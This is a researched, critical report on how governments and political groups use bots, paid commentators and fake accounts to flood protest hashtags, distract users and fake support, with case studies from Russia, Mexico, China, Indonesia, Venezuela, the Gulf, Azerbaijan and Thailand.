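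The attackers had used about 3 percent of this pool. Thomas and colleagues concluded that a dealer had created the accounts for sale, and that the attackers had bought some and prepared them for use. The unused accounts had no connections, while the attackers' accounts followed one another. The median bot had 122 followers, 85 percent of them other bots in the attack. The researchers were unsure why the attackers had linked the accounts, but suggested it might have been to prevent suspension or improve the posts' search ranking.

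The accounts were probably a small part of the operation's cost. Chris Grier, one of the three researchers, later helped buy accounts from dealers with Twitter's permission and found that a thousand typically cost around $40, according to MIT Technology Review's *Buying 120,000 Twitter Accounts Reveals New Way to Block Spam* (2013). At that price, the 25,860 Moscow bots would have cost a little over $1,000. Dealers promoted accounts that had been registered months earlier, perhaps because Twitter was slower to block them.

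The attackers also needed computers they could log in from without arousing suspicion. On 6 December they used 11,356 internet addresses. Only 1 percent of bot logins came from Russia, compared with 56 percent of genuine users' logins. Japan accounted for the largest share of bot logins, 14 percent. A blacklist of machines that send spam or spread malware included 39 percent of the bots' addresses, which suggests that the attackers were using other people's infected computers. But the list also included 21 percent of genuine users' addresses, which weakens this evidence.

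#### What people searching saw

Twitter offered two kinds of search at the time. Real-time search listed the newest tweets first. Relevance search favoured popular tweets and tweets from accounts close to the searcher's own contacts and interests, and gave some weight to how recent a tweet was. Thomas and colleagues describe relevance search as the default in December 2011. Their records show about 1.1 million relevance searches for the attacked hashtags and about 233,000 real-time ones, so most searches in this attack did not return a chronological list. MarTech dates the move away from newest-first results to 2016, so Twitter may have changed its default again in between.

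Relevance search returned 53 percent fewer bot tweets than real-time search. Among the five most recent relevance results, which appeared at the top of the page, the reduction was 64 percent. Reductions of this size can increase the number of useful posts a reader sees several times over. In the earlier example, where 90 percent of posts are junk, a page of 15 chronological results has one or two useful posts. If ranking removes 53 percent of the junk and fills the gaps with genuine posts, the page has eight or nine.

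Thomas and colleagues do not report what share of either kind of search result came from bots, so it is unclear how much bot content remained. They also counted every account outside the bot list as legitimate, including any trolls posting by hand. Their data cover the results Twitter returned, which were often more than people read, and do not show whether anyone missed a march because of the bots.

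#### Who did it

Nobody has identified the attacker. Thomas and colleagues thought a single party controlled all the accounts, because the accounts followed one another and posted similar material for months. In May 2011, long before the election, 4,215 of them posted their first tweets, mocking a prominent Russian anti-corruption blogger. The accounts sent almost 1.8 million tweets before the December attack, though hardly anyone can have read the early ones, because they had no hashtags and the accounts had no genuine followers.

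This suggests a buyer with a lasting political interest rather than a dealer renting the accounts to one customer after another, but it does not show that the buyer was the Russian state. Goncharov told ABC News that people were doing this "for the Kremlin", but his evidence was the content and speed of the tweets, which would be the same if a loyal businessman had paid for them. The foreign logins are not evidence of a foreign attacker, since anyone who rents infected computers can appear to be in Japan.

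### Five floods compared

The Moscow attack was one of several at the time. In *Five Incidents, One Theme* (2013), Verkamp and Gupta examined five political events of 2011 and 2012 in which spam overwhelmed popular hashtags, two concerning China and one each concerning Syria, Russia and Mexico. The spam differed so much between events that they found it hard to generalise, and the spammers were learning to imitate human activity closely. In all five, however, the spammers had registered their accounts in blocks and given them automatically generated usernames.

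A platform's filter tuned to the text or posting rhythm of one flood may therefore miss the next one, but all five attackers left a clue in the registration records. Checking those records would also let platforms act earlier. Most of the accounts in the Moscow pool had been unused for months, so Twitter could have removed them before anybody bought them.

Five cases is a small sample, though, and researchers are more likely to notice a flood when the account names look like random characters. A study like this one might not include an attacker who spread registrations over a year and chose believable names.

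### #YaMeCanse, Mexico, 2014

On 7 November 2014 Mexico's attorney general, Jesús Murillo Karam, ended a press conference about the 43 missing Ayotzinapa students with the words "Ya me cansé" (I am tired). Within minutes, thousands of people were using the phrase as a hashtag to say what they were tired of. An hour later, activists were using it to call for a street protest, according to one interviewed for the BBC's *'I am tired'*. By then their group worked like a media agency, with professionals from advertising, television, film and radio planning what to post. The hashtag peaked on 21 November at 500,000 posts. The analytics firm Crimson Hexagon counted just over 2 million tweets in its first month, while the BBC put the figure at more than 4 million.

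Flooding a hashtag can bury information that protesters need on the street. During a march in Mexico City on 1 December, journalists and human rights defenders used a related hashtag, #RompeElMiedo ("break the fear"), to document abuses. Someone posted a map under it with a zone marked in red, warning protesters to avoid the area because it was full of police. Bots filled the hashtag with spam 20 to 30 minutes later, according to Vice's *How Mexican Twitter Bots Shut Down Dissent*.

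Erin Gallagher, an American journalist in Pennsylvania, was following the march and watched this happen live. She told the Committee to Protect Journalists that the posts were nonsense, made up of random words and symbols, and that the hashtag became unusable (Ellerbeck, *Disrupting the Debate*). Arrests and beatings soon followed. Gallagher said the police might have beaten the same people even if the warnings had reached them, but she thought losing access to the hashtag had put protesters in real danger.

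#### Why the hashtag stopped trending

In early December, #YaMeCanse disappeared from Mexico's trending list after 26 days in a row, and many users blamed bots. Remezcla's *Was the #YaMeCansé Hashtag Hijacked By EPN Twitter Bots?* explained the theory that Twitter removed hashtags from the list if their traffic looked like spam, so an attacker could get a genuine hashtag removed by spamming it. The article found the timing suspicious because the hashtag still had more than 100,000 tweets in the first days of December, but acknowledged that nobody could check the theory unless Twitter revealed how its algorithm worked.

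Trending lists favour sudden bursts over steady use, so a hashtag that has been popular for almost four weeks can drop off without any attack. Spam may still have hastened its fall, but the disappearance alone is not enough to tell whether it did.

#### Moving to numbered hashtags

Protesters responded by adding a number to the hashtag. The BBC reported that #YaMeCanse2 soon became Mexico's top trend, with more than 900,000 mentions. When spam spread to that hashtag too, people moved to #YaMeCanse3, #YaMeCanse4, and so on, with strong use up to #YaMeCanse25.

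Three years earlier, during the Moscow attack, Ethan Zuckerman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had told Ferran that it would be practically impossible to spread word of a new hashtag once a flood had ruined the old one. The Mexican protesters got around this by choosing new hashtags that anyone who knew the old one could guess. The trending algorithm also treated each new hashtag as new. However, the bots' operators could guess the next hashtag too.

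Switching also divided the conversation. According to the Crimson Hexagon data, four versions of the hashtag were in heavy use at once by 9 December and remained so for most of the following week. People looking for news had to check several of them or they could easily miss posts.

#### What the 2016 study found

The main academic evidence is *On the influence of social bots in online protests* (Suárez-Serrato, Roberts and colleagues, 2016), a preliminary study of the first five hashtags, from #YaMeCanse to #YaMeCanse5. The researchers ran the accounts that used these hashtags through BotOrNot, software that gives each account a bot score. BotOrNot's text classifiers had been trained on English tweets and were of little use on Spanish ones, so the researchers relied on features that do not depend on language, such as when an account posts.

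The researchers' data contain 28,159 accounts. Between 4 and 5 percent of the accounts under each hashtag, 1,237 in all, had a timing score above 0.65, their threshold for a likely bot. Another 10 to 14 percent no longer existed when they looked them up. The researchers thought many of these had probably been bots, and treated their estimates as lower bounds.

These figures are uncertain. The total of 28,159 is the sum of the counts for the five hashtags, so anyone who used more than one probably appears more than once. Some of the people who deleted their accounts may have been protesters who wanted to leave no trace. The share flagged by timing is almost the same under every hashtag, which could mean either that bots followed the protesters in constant proportion or that the software wrongly flags about one person in 25. The software might also miss a paid operator typing into 150 accounts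 by hand, like the woman who confessed to Alberto Escorcia.

The researchers' data cannot show that bots played a "critical role" in disrupting communication about the protest, although their abstract says so. Activists had collected the 152,757 tweets only for short periods, as each hashtag was becoming popular. The total is under 4 percent of the 4.4 million uses of #YaMeCanse alone. The accounts analysed under the original hashtag come from 26 to 30 November, just before it dropped off the trending list, so the sample may miss much of the attack.

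To show causation, the researchers would have needed to track bot posts over time and test whether people changed hashtags or stopped talking to one another after the volume rose. They left that to future work. Escorcia collected the tweets and is also the source of the troll operator's confession, so both pieces of evidence depend on one activist, though nothing suggests that he altered the data.

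#### The figure of 75,000 bots

Press reports about these protests often mention 75,000 bots. The number comes from a talk Gallagher gave at a hackers' camp in Germany in August 2015, which Vice reported. It refers to all automated accounts in Mexico that worked against protests and critics of the government, not to the accounts under #YaMeCanse. People called them Peñabots, after President Enrique Peña Nieto. The 1,237 accounts flagged in the 2016 study come from a small sample of five hashtags, so neither number can be used to check the other. The larger figure has weaker support because the reports that repeat it do not explain how the accounts were counted.

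The name Peñabots also implies a direct link to the Peña Nieto administration that no one has shown. Experts told Ellerbeck that all Mexico's political factions were using bots by then, and Gallagher warned that some of what people took for spam may have been sincere support for the government. She also said it was hard to draw a direct line from the administration to the accounts, according to Motherboard's *The Protest Mexico's Pro-Government Twitter Bots Couldn't Silence*. Andrés Sepúlveda, a jailed Colombian hacker, said Peña Nieto's 2012 campaign had hired him and that he had run 30,000 Twitter bots for it. Bloomberg, which published his story, could not corroborate every detail.

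### Hijacking a hashtag with another message

Spammers can also fill a hashtag with posts that make sense but serve a different cause, which researchers call hashtag hijacking. A reader can dismiss a string of random characters in half a second, but she may need four seconds to recognise a plausible news item as propaganda. With nine such news items for each useful post, she spends 36 seconds on them, compared with four and a half seconds on nine strings of random characters. People may also like or repost the plausible posts, so they do better than gibberish in ranked search.

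A Jakarta media company called InsightID used the method against supporters of independence for West Papua, a region under Indonesian rule. Its accounts had fake or stolen profile photos, some of K-pop stars, and posted good news about investment in the region under hashtags such as #freewestpapua, according to BBC's *Papua unrest*. One message said Indonesia had invited the United Nations to assess the situation in Papua, although the UN had complained that its official visit had still not happened more than a year after an agreement.

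Facebook's investigation also traced the operation to InsightID, according to Bellingcat's *Investigating Information* (2019). Twitter removed 795 accounts. The data it released, summarised by ASPI, an Australian think tank, contained 36,357 tweets, about 46 per account, and 80 percent of them carried hashtags. The total was far smaller than in Moscow, but these accounts were posting messages meant for people to read. The evidence identifies the contractor but not who hired it.

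A study of a later Indonesian protest shows that hijackers don't always work for the government, or even oppose the protest. In 2021 President Joko Widodo opened several areas to investment in alcohol, and conservative Muslims in particular objected. *Using Network Analysis on Twitter Data to Identify Threats* (Danaditya, 2021) analyzes tweets with the protest's hashtags and groups hashtags that often appeared in the same tweets. One group belonged to K-pop fans, who had added protest hashtags to posts about the band BTS. Another contained calls to impeach the president and other opposition talking points.

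A third group consisted of 3,591 random four-character hashtags, such as #fa17 and #5cn2, and 94 percent of them appeared only once. They accompanied stock messages with thousands of small variations, many of which promoted an Islamic caliphate in Indonesia. In one template, the poster said they had noticed over a period, which varied between tweets, that many people in Jakarta were now "aware" of the caliphate, and asked a named user for their view. The random hashtags may have been meant to make near-identical tweets look different to Twitter's filters, though Danaditya doesn't say so.

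Danaditya's software classed 21 percent of accounts in the protest data as bots. In the four-character group the share was only slightly higher, at 24 percent, but a further 38 percent had since been suspended or deleted. Danaditya suspected an organised operation by sympathisers of the caliphate movement, who shared the protesters' demand and wanted to add their own by reaching devout Muslims already angry about alcohol.

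The operation even seems to have helped the protest. Danaditya credits the bots in this group with getting #MirasPangkalSejutaMaksiat, roughly "alcohol is the root of a million sins", onto Indonesia's trending list on 28 February, though genuine protesters were also using the hashtag and may have contributed. None of the hijackers took over the conversation, because no competing topic attracted a large enough cluster of tweets. Widodo withdrew the decree shortly afterwards.

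### What activists and platforms did about it

Mexican protesters were able to keep going by changing hashtags, and they lost little by it. This probably worked because #YaMeCanse already had a huge following and a full-time team who could announce each change. The activist who spoke to the BBC described watching the hashtag rise and fall as "almost like a full-time job". A small group without well-known supporters would have had more trouble telling people which hashtag to use next.

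Protesters did better in September 2015, on the first anniversary of the students' disappearance. Their main hashtag, #DiaDeLaIndignacion ("day of indignation"), attracted heavy pro-government spam, but Motherboard reported that genuine users seemed to have much less trouble finding one another than before. This was a journalist's impression rather than a measurement. A cheerful rival hashtag promoted by the bots drew only about a third as many tweets. The article does not establish whether Twitter had improved its filters, the attack was weaker or the crowd was too big to drown out. By the arithmetic above, the size of the crowd alone could have made a large difference.

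Of the platforms' measures, relevance ranking has the best evidence behind it, because Thomas and colleagues could compare it with unranked search during the same attack. It also doesn't require anyone to decide which accounts are bots while the attack is going on. But it can push down tweets from a new eyewitness with no followers, whose account looks much like a new bot. This is a problem for someone trying to find out which street the police have just closed, because a popular tweet from an hour ago won't have that information.

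Suspending accounts works more slowly. Twitter had suspended 94 percent of the Moscow bots by the time the researchers analysed the attack, but their paper does not show how many it had suspended while people were still searching for news of the protest. Removing accounts before they are used looks more promising, and the researchers' four naming patterns could have identified hundreds of thousands of dormant accounts. The method is fragile because dealers could change the patterns if they learned them, so the researchers kept them secret.

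Spam filters on trending lists can backfire. If Mexican activists were right that spam could get a hashtag removed from the list, attackers could easily use the filter to suppress a hashtag. Twitter never confirmed this, and a platform that published its rules to settle the matter would also tell attackers what to avoid.

X has since tightened registration, but this doesn't affect accounts that already exist. Zhang (2026), in *X Uncovers 200,000 Chinese Bot Accounts as State-Linked Influence Networks Persist*, reported that in January 2026 X's then head of product accused the Chinese government of using accounts created before the restrictions to fill search results with pornography during political unrest.

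## Diverting attention and faking support

Governments can also change the subject elsewhere on a platform or fake support for themselves, without interfering with a protest's hashtags. A cheerful post about the country's progress can do both. Neither tactic requires software, and in the best-documented case people wrote the posts by hand.

### The Zhanggong emails

In December 2014 an anonymous blogger known as Xiaolan published the emails of the Internet Propaganda Office in Zhanggong, a district of about 470,000 people in the Chinese province of Jiangxi. According to China Digital Times' *Thousands of Local Internet Propaganda Emails Leaked*, the archive contained more than 2,700 emails, along with lists of "Internet commentators" and summaries of their work. Chinese internet users call such people the 50-cent party, after a rumour that the government pays them half a yuan for each post.

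King, Pan and Roberts (2017), in *How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction*, were the first to analyse the archive systematically. They extracted 43,757 posts that commentators had sent to the propaganda office to claim credit for their work. Almost all the commentators were government employees. More than 200 offices, including the tax bureau, the sports bureau and the district court, supplied 99.3 percent of the posts. The propaganda office itself wrote a fifth. The researchers found no evidence that anyone was paid per post, and guessed that commenting was part of the job or counted in performance reviews.

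They also looked extensively for signs of bots and concluded that a person had written each post. The emails led them to 498 active accounts on Weibo, a Chinese platform similar to Twitter. They classed 41 percent of these as accounts used almost entirely for government posts under invented names, which makes their operators trolls. The other 59 percent were apparently genuine personal accounts. Their owners mixed official messages with posts about their children, pop stars and funny videos, so a search for fake accounts would miss them.

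Identical posts are weak evidence of bots, since civil servants working as commentators produce them too. Before an official's online question-and-answer session, the office sent its commentators seven "discussion points", one of which praised taxi drivers for using their meters more reliably. Quartz's *Hacked emails reveal China's elaborate and absurd internet propaganda machine* found four of the seven word for word in the session's forum.

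### What the posts said

Journalists, scholars and Chinese internet users had mostly assumed that the 50-cent party argues with the government's critics. To test this, the researchers compared the leaked posts with posts by people whom other users had accused of belonging to the party. They sorted both sets into five kinds. "Cheerleading" covers patriotism, slogans, gratitude and tributes to heroes; one leaked post read "I love China". The figures below are percentages.

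| Posts | Cheerleading | Praise or suggestions without argument | Factual reports | Arguing | Taunting foreign countries or pro-Western views |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By people accused of being commentators | 5 | 22 | 8 | 36 | 29 |
| In the leaked emails | About 80 | 14 | Small | Near 0 | Near 0 |
| All posts by the leaked Weibo accounts | 51 | 23 | 20 | 6 | Near 0 |
| By other suspected commentators in Zhanggong | 57 | 22 | 16 | Near 0 | 4 |
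| By suspected commentators in 100 other counties | 64 | 9 | 18 | 4 | 4 |

People accused of being 50-cent commentators mostly argued and taunted, which the real commentators hardly ever did. The researchers sorted a random sample of 200 leaked posts by hand and found none that did either. People who call a stranger a 50-cent commentator for defending the government are probably wrong most of the time.

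Commentators might have sent only their most cheerful posts to the office, so the researchers also downloaded everything the leaked Weibo accounts had posted. Arguing was still rare in this full set, but cheerleading made up about 51 percent of it, compared with about 80 percent of the posts sent to the office. This suggests that the office did receive a rosier selection.

To find commentators who were not in the leaked archive, the researchers looked for Weibo accounts that had commented on or forwarded a post by the local government and had ten or fewer followers. Many of the single-purpose accounts fit both rules. In Zhanggong, 1,031 accounts met them, 829 of which do not appear in the leak. The researchers then applied the rules to 100 counties chosen at random from 1,338 that were organised like Zhanggong.

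To check the results, the researchers posed as ordinary citizens and sent suspected commentators private messages that praised their writing and asked whether they had any experience of online commenting or "public opinion guidance", the official term for this work. Among those who replied, 59 percent of suspects said yes, compared with 57 percent of commentators known from the leak and 19 percent of users who were almost certainly not commentators. If the suspects had included many ordinary users, their figure should have been well below 57 percent. The evidence is good but not conclusive, because only 6.5 percent replied and the researchers kept the sample size secret to protect those involved.

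### From 44,000 posts to 448 million

King and colleagues estimated that the government fabricates about 448 million posts a year. They reached this figure in five steps:

1. The archive contains 30,215 posts from the 365 days that began on 11 February 2013.
2. It includes only 202 of the 1,031 single-purpose Weibo accounts in Zhanggong. If it misses other posts in the same proportion, the district produced 30,215 × 1,031 / 202, or about 154,000 posts that year.
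3. Zhanggong had about 290,000 internet users if 62 percent of residents were online, the national rate for towns and cities. That makes 0.531 posts per user.
4. Applied to urban and rural internet users in Jiangxi, this rate gives 10.65 million posts for the province.
5. Dividing by Jiangxi's 14.68 million internet users gives 0.7255 posts per user. Multiplying by China's 617.58 million users gives 448 million.

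The second step multiplies the total by five on little evidence, because single-purpose Weibo accounts published only 689 of the leaked posts, or 1.6 percent. The fourth and fifth steps also use different counts of Jiangxi's internet users. The fourth implies about 20 million because it applies national rates of internet use to the province, while the fifth uses 14.68 million. Applying Zhanggong's 0.531 posts per user directly to the whole country would give about 328 million posts. The higher figure holds if internet use in Zhanggong was as far below the national urban rate as Jiangxi's was below the overall national rate.

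An early draft put the total at 488 million, the number the Los Angeles Times reported in *Who needs censorship?* (2016). The researchers give no margin of error, but they list their assumptions so that others can change them. Their work better supports a total in the hundreds of millions than any exact number.

Even that total is small beside everything else people post. About 53 percent of the fabricated posts went to government websites, which leaves 212 million among roughly 80 billion posts a year on commercial platforms, or about one in 380. The published article gives one in 178 because it counts all 448 million fabricated posts, including those on government sites. At either ratio, the posts could not crowd out other subjects if commentators spread them evenly over the year.

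### Distraction or routine propaganda?

The commentators' posts in the archive came in bursts, and King and colleagues infer from the timing that the government wanted to distract people from events that might lead to protest. After riots in Shanshan, in the Xinjiang region, in 2013, the Zhanggong office circulated an email at 5:30 p.m. that called the violence terrorism and highlighted three popular posts about it. By 8 p.m. it had told the city government that it had created hundreds of posts on subjects such as local economic development and the "China Dream", President Xi Jinping's slogan. Another 3,500 posts followed an explosion at a railway station in Urumqi, Xinjiang's capital, in May 2014.

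The largest burst is harder to interpret. More than 18,000 posts, about 41 percent of the archive, honoured revolutionary martyrs around Qingming, the festival when families tend their ancestors' graves. The researchers point out that people have used the festival to protest before, and that the authorities order local governments to be vigilant then. But a propaganda office might well praise martyrs on a day for remembering the dead even if it feared no protest.

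Distraction also doesn't explain the choice of websites well. People considering joining a march are unlikely to read the comments on a county government's site. Posts there may have been meant to flatter local officials or fill a quota, much as Russian governors' staff use bots to impress their superiors. King and colleagues accept that routine propaganda could explain some of the activity, but reply that cheerleading departs from the propaganda department's traditional work of shaping opinion and that too many bursts of posts coincide with tense moments.

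If they are right, the government follows two rules. It avoids arguing about controversial subjects, because arguing keeps people talking about them and because Beijing learns from criticism which local officials are failing. It uses censorship or distraction when a discussion could bring people onto the streets. This adds to Kuran's model of why people join revolts. Chinese citizens already know that others have grievances, so one more complaint changes little, but news that others are about to act could change what everyone expects.

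The researchers did not measure whether anybody was distracted. They warn that the police or the Communist Youth League may run similar operations by different rules, so some Chinese state accounts may not avoid argument. OpenAI's reports, described earlier, cover a quite different kind of operation, in which police teams smear dissidents.

The state-run *Global Times* responded to the early draft with an editorial that defended public opinion guidance and did not dispute the findings, which King and colleagues treated as a tacit admission. They then estimated readers' support for the policy from comments that took a position on it. On the newspaper's own site, 82 percent of these comments supported the policy, compared with 30 percent on Weibo. A reader who judged public opinion from the official site would have greatly overestimated the policy's popularity, even if none of the comments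 were fabricated.

### Pro-government bots in Russia

Stukal and colleagues studied what made pro-government Twitter bots in Russia more active. They collected about 32 million Russian-language tweets about politics from 2015 to 2018. Using a classifier designed to avoid mistaking people for bots, and a second one for political leaning, they identified 1,516 bots that they could confidently call pro-government.

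One hypothesis was that the bots' operators wanted to keep citizens off the streets, in which case the bots should react to demonstrations. The other was that they wanted to control what people talked about online, in which case the bots should react when the opposition was posting heavily. Both aims call for the same tactics, so only the timing of the bots' activity can distinguish them.

The researchers identified street protests from a database of news events, which they checked by hand and supplemented, and kept those with at least 1,000 participants. They measured online activity by tracking 15 accounts belonging to activists, independent journalists and sympathetic media. They defined a spike as a day when these accounts posted at least five times as many tweets as on a median day in the surrounding two months. Only two of the 24 spike days were also protest days.

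They then fitted a regression that predicts each bot's daily number of tweets from whether there was a protest, whether there was an online spike and which month it was. The model gives each bot its own usual rate of posting and its own reaction to each kind of event, so a few hyperactive bots do not determine the overall result. It also includes ten randomly chosen days away from any protest as a benchmark. The researchers calculated how many tweets the model predicts for each bot with and without an event, and averaged the differences. Because they ran 191 statistical tests, they required much stronger evidence than usual for each one.

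| What the bots did | On days of heavy opposition tweeting | On street protest days |
|---|---|---|
| Tweets per bot | About one more | About a quarter of a tweet more |
| Range of accounts retweeted | Wider, with roughly twice the protest effect | Wider |
| Tweets mentioning Vladimir Putin | About half a tweet more per bot | Fewer than usual |
| Tweets mentioning Alexei Navalny | Barely different from random days | A very small increase |

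The bots therefore reacted to both protests and online opposition activity, but more to the online activity. Stukal and colleagues estimate that its effect on the number of tweets was 2.7 times that of protests. Retweeting a wider range of accounts is consistent with an attempt to distract readers, because it shows them more unrelated news. It may also result partly from the higher volume, since a bot that retweets more will usually draw on more accounts.

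The bots did not cheer more for Putin during street protests, although the researchers had expected this from the behaviour of Chinese commentators. Evidence that the bots attacked Navalny is weak. Even counting every mention of him as hostile, the researchers found only a tiny rise on protest days. These bots seem to have made little effort to smear the best-known opposition leader when it might have mattered most, though other accounts may have done so.

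One extra tweet a day from each of the 1,516 bots studied adds up to about 1,500, including about 750 that mention Putin. Stukal and colleagues call these totals a lower bound because they studied only the bots they were surest about, and their classifier misses sophisticated ones that could also fool a human reader. Another estimate puts the number of pro-government bots on Russian Twitter at around 30,000. If all of those had behaved the same way, they would have added 30,000 tweets a day, but the 1,516 were among the most openly partisan and may not be typical.

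The whole collection averages about 22,000 political tweets a day, so the measured increase equals about 7 percent of an average day's total. The bots that flooded Moscow's hashtags in 2011 could post enough tweets in a minute to match that increase.

It is less certain that the opposition's tweets caused the reaction. A major scandal could make activists post more and also give headline-sharing bots more to share. Comparison with random days does not rule this out, because most random days have no scandal. Stukal and colleagues argue against a simpler explanation, that the bots were programmed to answer activists automatically. If so, bot tweets should have risen in step with activists' tweets, but a fivefold jump in activists' tweets came with only one more tweet per bot.

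### Venezuela's politicians change the subject

Politicians can also divert attention under their own names, without using bots. In February 2014, protesters in Venezuela began a campaign to remove President Nicolás Maduro, called La Salida ("the exit"), and their blockades paralysed parts of Caracas until 8 May. Munger, Bonneau and colleagues (2018), in *Elites Tweet to Get Feet Off the Streets*, collected more than 100,000 tweets by 121 members of the National Assembly, 65 from the government's side and 56 from the opposition.

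They wanted to know how many subjects each side was talking about. They ran a topic model, software that finds groups of words that tend to occur together, and estimated what share of each side's tweets on each day belonged to each topic. From the shares p they calculated:

topic diversity = −Σ p × log₂(p)

The score is 0 if all the tweets concern one topic, 1 if they divide evenly between two and 3 if they divide evenly among eight. A side that wants to change the subject should score higher once a protest starts, and a side that wants to keep attention on the protest should score lower.

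Both sides behaved as expected. The government's deputies had been narrowing their range of subjects for weeks, but abruptly widened it just before the blockades began, while the opposition's deputies kept narrowing theirs. By about 10 April, when the government held televised talks with moderate opponents, its deputies had returned to their earlier level of focus. They were more focused than the opposition throughout, which suggests tighter coordination, so only the change during the crisis is evidence of diversion.

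Government deputies also began to use more hashtags of 20 characters or longer, which set the topic of a conversation. One translates roughly as "on bended knee with Nicolás Maduro", a local expression of loyalty. Opposition deputies preferred short hashtags such as #Nicolás, and put several in one tweet to connect different groups. Some of the government's long hashtags did concern the protest, including one that urged people to disconnect from the blockades.

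The purpose-built hashtags make a deliberate strategy more likely than disarray, which could also lead a party to talk about more subjects. The result on topic diversity is less secure because a different kind of topic model only partly supported it. Munger and colleagues did not test whether the strategy worked.

A year later, bots were doing little to amplify Venezuela's leading politicians. *Political Bots and the Manipulation of Public Opinion in Venezuela* (Forelle, Howard and colleagues, 2015) examined which apps people had used to retweet posts by six prominent politicians from January to May 2015. About 2 percent of the 205,077 retweets came from services built for automatic posting, such as Botize. The share was 2.0 percent for Maduro, 0.7 percent for Diosdado Cabello, the speaker of the assembly, and 4.4 percent for Leopoldo López, the jailed leader of the radical opposition party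 Voluntad Popular.

The most active bots supported López's party. Many presented themselves as its local branches, and Forelle and colleagues thought they were probably set up by the party rather than by opponents trying to embarrass it. Most of them promoted harmless things such as public appearances.

The method probably undercounts bots, because it misses programs that post through ordinary apps. Twitter supplied only the latest 100 retweets of a tweet at a time, and the five months studied included no crisis on the scale of 2014. One app, Retuitear al Presidente ("retweet the president"), promoted only Maduro. If supporters installed it on their own accounts, they were running partly automated "cyborg" accounts rather than pretending to be someone else.

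### Fake support for climate summits

In 2023 the United Arab Emirates hosted COP28, the annual UN climate conference, under Sultan Al Jaber, who also ran the state oil company. Campaigners objected, while Twitter accounts that appeared to belong to idealistic young people defended the choice. Marc Owen Jones, a disinformation researcher at Hamad Bin Khalifa University in Qatar, traced a network of at least 100 fake accounts and 30,000 tweets, according to Carrington's *Fake social media posts defend UAE presidency of vital climate summit*. Jones identified the accounts by signs such as creation in batches, matching language and posting times, and AI-made or stock photographs. One portrait still had a visible label identifying it as fake.

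Some accounts targeted individual critics. *Fake Twitter 'blondes' promote UAE climate summit* (Lloyd Parry and Chopra, 2023) reports that when Romain Ioualalen of Oil Change International warned that the summit could slow the move away from fossil fuels, a supposed lawyer called Caitlin and a supposed ecologist called Emma replied with praise for Al Jaber. Fifteen accounts replied similarly to the Centre for Climate Reporting, which had accused Al Jaber's team of "greenwashing" Wikipedia. Such replies reach the critic's own readers, so the fake accounts need no followers. Jones told Carrington that newspapers had quoted some of the invented people as if they were real.

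The summit's organisers said outsiders had created the accounts to discredit COP28, and crude fakes can embarrass the side they praise. But some of the accounts were more than two years old, and the network also promoted the Emirates' foreign policy, which makes a hoax seem less likely. Jones thought a communications company working for the Emirates was almost certainly responsible, but admitted that "getting a smoking gun is really hard". He works at a university in a rival state, but the Climate Action Against Disinformation coalition independently found at least 28 accounts tweeting in suspicious patterns.

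The next host, Azerbaijan, attracted similar support. The campaign group Global Witness (2024) identified 71 suspicious accounts on X. It found that in July, seven of the ten posts with the most engagement under the summit's official hashtags criticised Azerbaijan's role in its conflict with Armenia. In September, all ten came from the summit's official account. Nearly all the suspicious accounts were under six months old, and at least seven used the same profile picture, according to Jezebel's *The Bots Are Out In Force For COP29 Host Azerbaijan*.

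Global Witness attributes the change to the new accounts, which is plausible because X counts reposts when it ranks search results. On a hashtag that few people use in July, a few dozen extra reposts could lift a post into the top ten. But an official account would normally post more as its summit approached, and ten posts at each date are a small sample. Recounting the top posts without the suspicious accounts' likes and reposts would show how much those accounts mattered.

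Before the summit opened, Global Witness had raised its count to 182 accounts. Its researcher Rosie Sharpe told the German broadcaster DW that the group could not be sure who had set them up. According to DW, X deleted most of the accounts Global Witness reported, but Sharpe said new ones kept appearing.

Jones found a larger network. SEJ's *Army Of Bots Promotes Petrostate Hosting Global Climate Talks*, which reproduces the opening of a Washington Post article, reports that at least 1,800 of the about 2,800 X accounts he examined were bots praising Azerbaijan as host. The Daily Climate's *Bots boost support for Azerbaijan’s hosting of climate summit* adds that they also called for Armenian prisoners to stay in jail. The press called the accounts bots, but their recent creation and similar posting patterns would also fit a group of paid staff. The evidence is stronger for coordination between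 fake accounts than for automation.

### The Thai army's network

Much fake support never reaches anyone. In October 2020, as young Thais protested against a government led by a former army chief, Twitter announced that it had removed 926 accounts it attributed to the Royal Thai Army. Using Twitter's data, Goldstein, Sinpeng and colleagues (2020) found in *Cheerleading Without Fans*, a report for the Stanford Internet Observatory, that only 455 of the accounts had ever tweeted. Their 21,385 tweets, an average of 47 each, promoted the army and the government and attacked the opposition Future Forward Party and its successor, Move Forward.

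According to The Diplomat's *More Evidence Emerges of Thai Royalist Influence Campaign* (2020), the accounts mainly posted large numbers of supportive replies to tweets from the army's public relations accounts and piled onto tweets by opposition figures. They were most active in February 2020, when a soldier carried out a mass shooting in the city of Korat and a court dissolved Future Forward. Both events were bad for the army's reputation, so the timing suggests that somebody was trying to limit the damage.

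The Thai operation had little chance of working. Citizen Lab's *How Thai Authorities Use Online Doxxing to Suppress Dissent* (2025) quotes the Stanford researchers' conclusion that the accounts had few followers, drew very little engagement, and were too few to divert public attention. Supportive replies under an army press account reach mainly people who already read it. By contrast, the COP28 accounts put some of their replies where critics' readers would see them, and the COP29 accounts boosted posts that already had some chance of ranking highly.

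It is unclear whether software ran the Thai accounts, and some testimony suggests that people did. Opposition members of parliament said that commanders had told troops to create several false identities each and had colour-coded their messages, Rappler reported. White messages praised the government, grey ones answered critics and black ones attacked the opposition. Soldiers who were ordered to open accounts and had no reason to care about them might well leave half of them unused.

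Twitter's removal covers only the accounts it caught, which may have been the easiest to detect. Fulcrum's *We Are Independent Trolls* gives another count of up to 17,562 accounts in a large operation during the 2020 protests, and reports that Move Forward has attributed 54,800 social media accounts to the military. The second figure comes from a party that the accounts attacked. Coconuts' *Twitter removes 926 accounts linked to Royal Thai Army disinformation* reported that the army denied using Twitter for operations against its own citizens and called it unfair to blame the military for messages from private accounts. The army has since told a parliamentary committee that it only corrects misleading information online, according to The Thaiger's *Thai Army denies online ops, says it’s just ‘correcting facts’*.

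## Discrediting and threatening activists

Some campaigns target individual activists to make them look corrupt or dangerous, frighten them, or get platforms to suspend their accounts. Nyst and Monaco's *State-Sponsored Trolling* (2018), written for the US research organisation Institute for the Future, examines such campaigns in seven countries.

In January 2014, the Ecuadorian state newspaper El Telégrafo published private emails between Martha Roldós, an investigative journalist and former congresswoman, and the National Endowment for Democracy, a US foundation that might have funded her work. The newspaper claimed that she was effectively a CIA agent. Many tweets and doctored pictures followed, some accusing her of involvement in the alleged assassination of her parents. Public radio and government television backed the newspaper's claims, and a week later President Rafael Correa repeated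 them in his weekly television address. Correa later told critics in general that "we will send 10,000 tweets calling you a coward".

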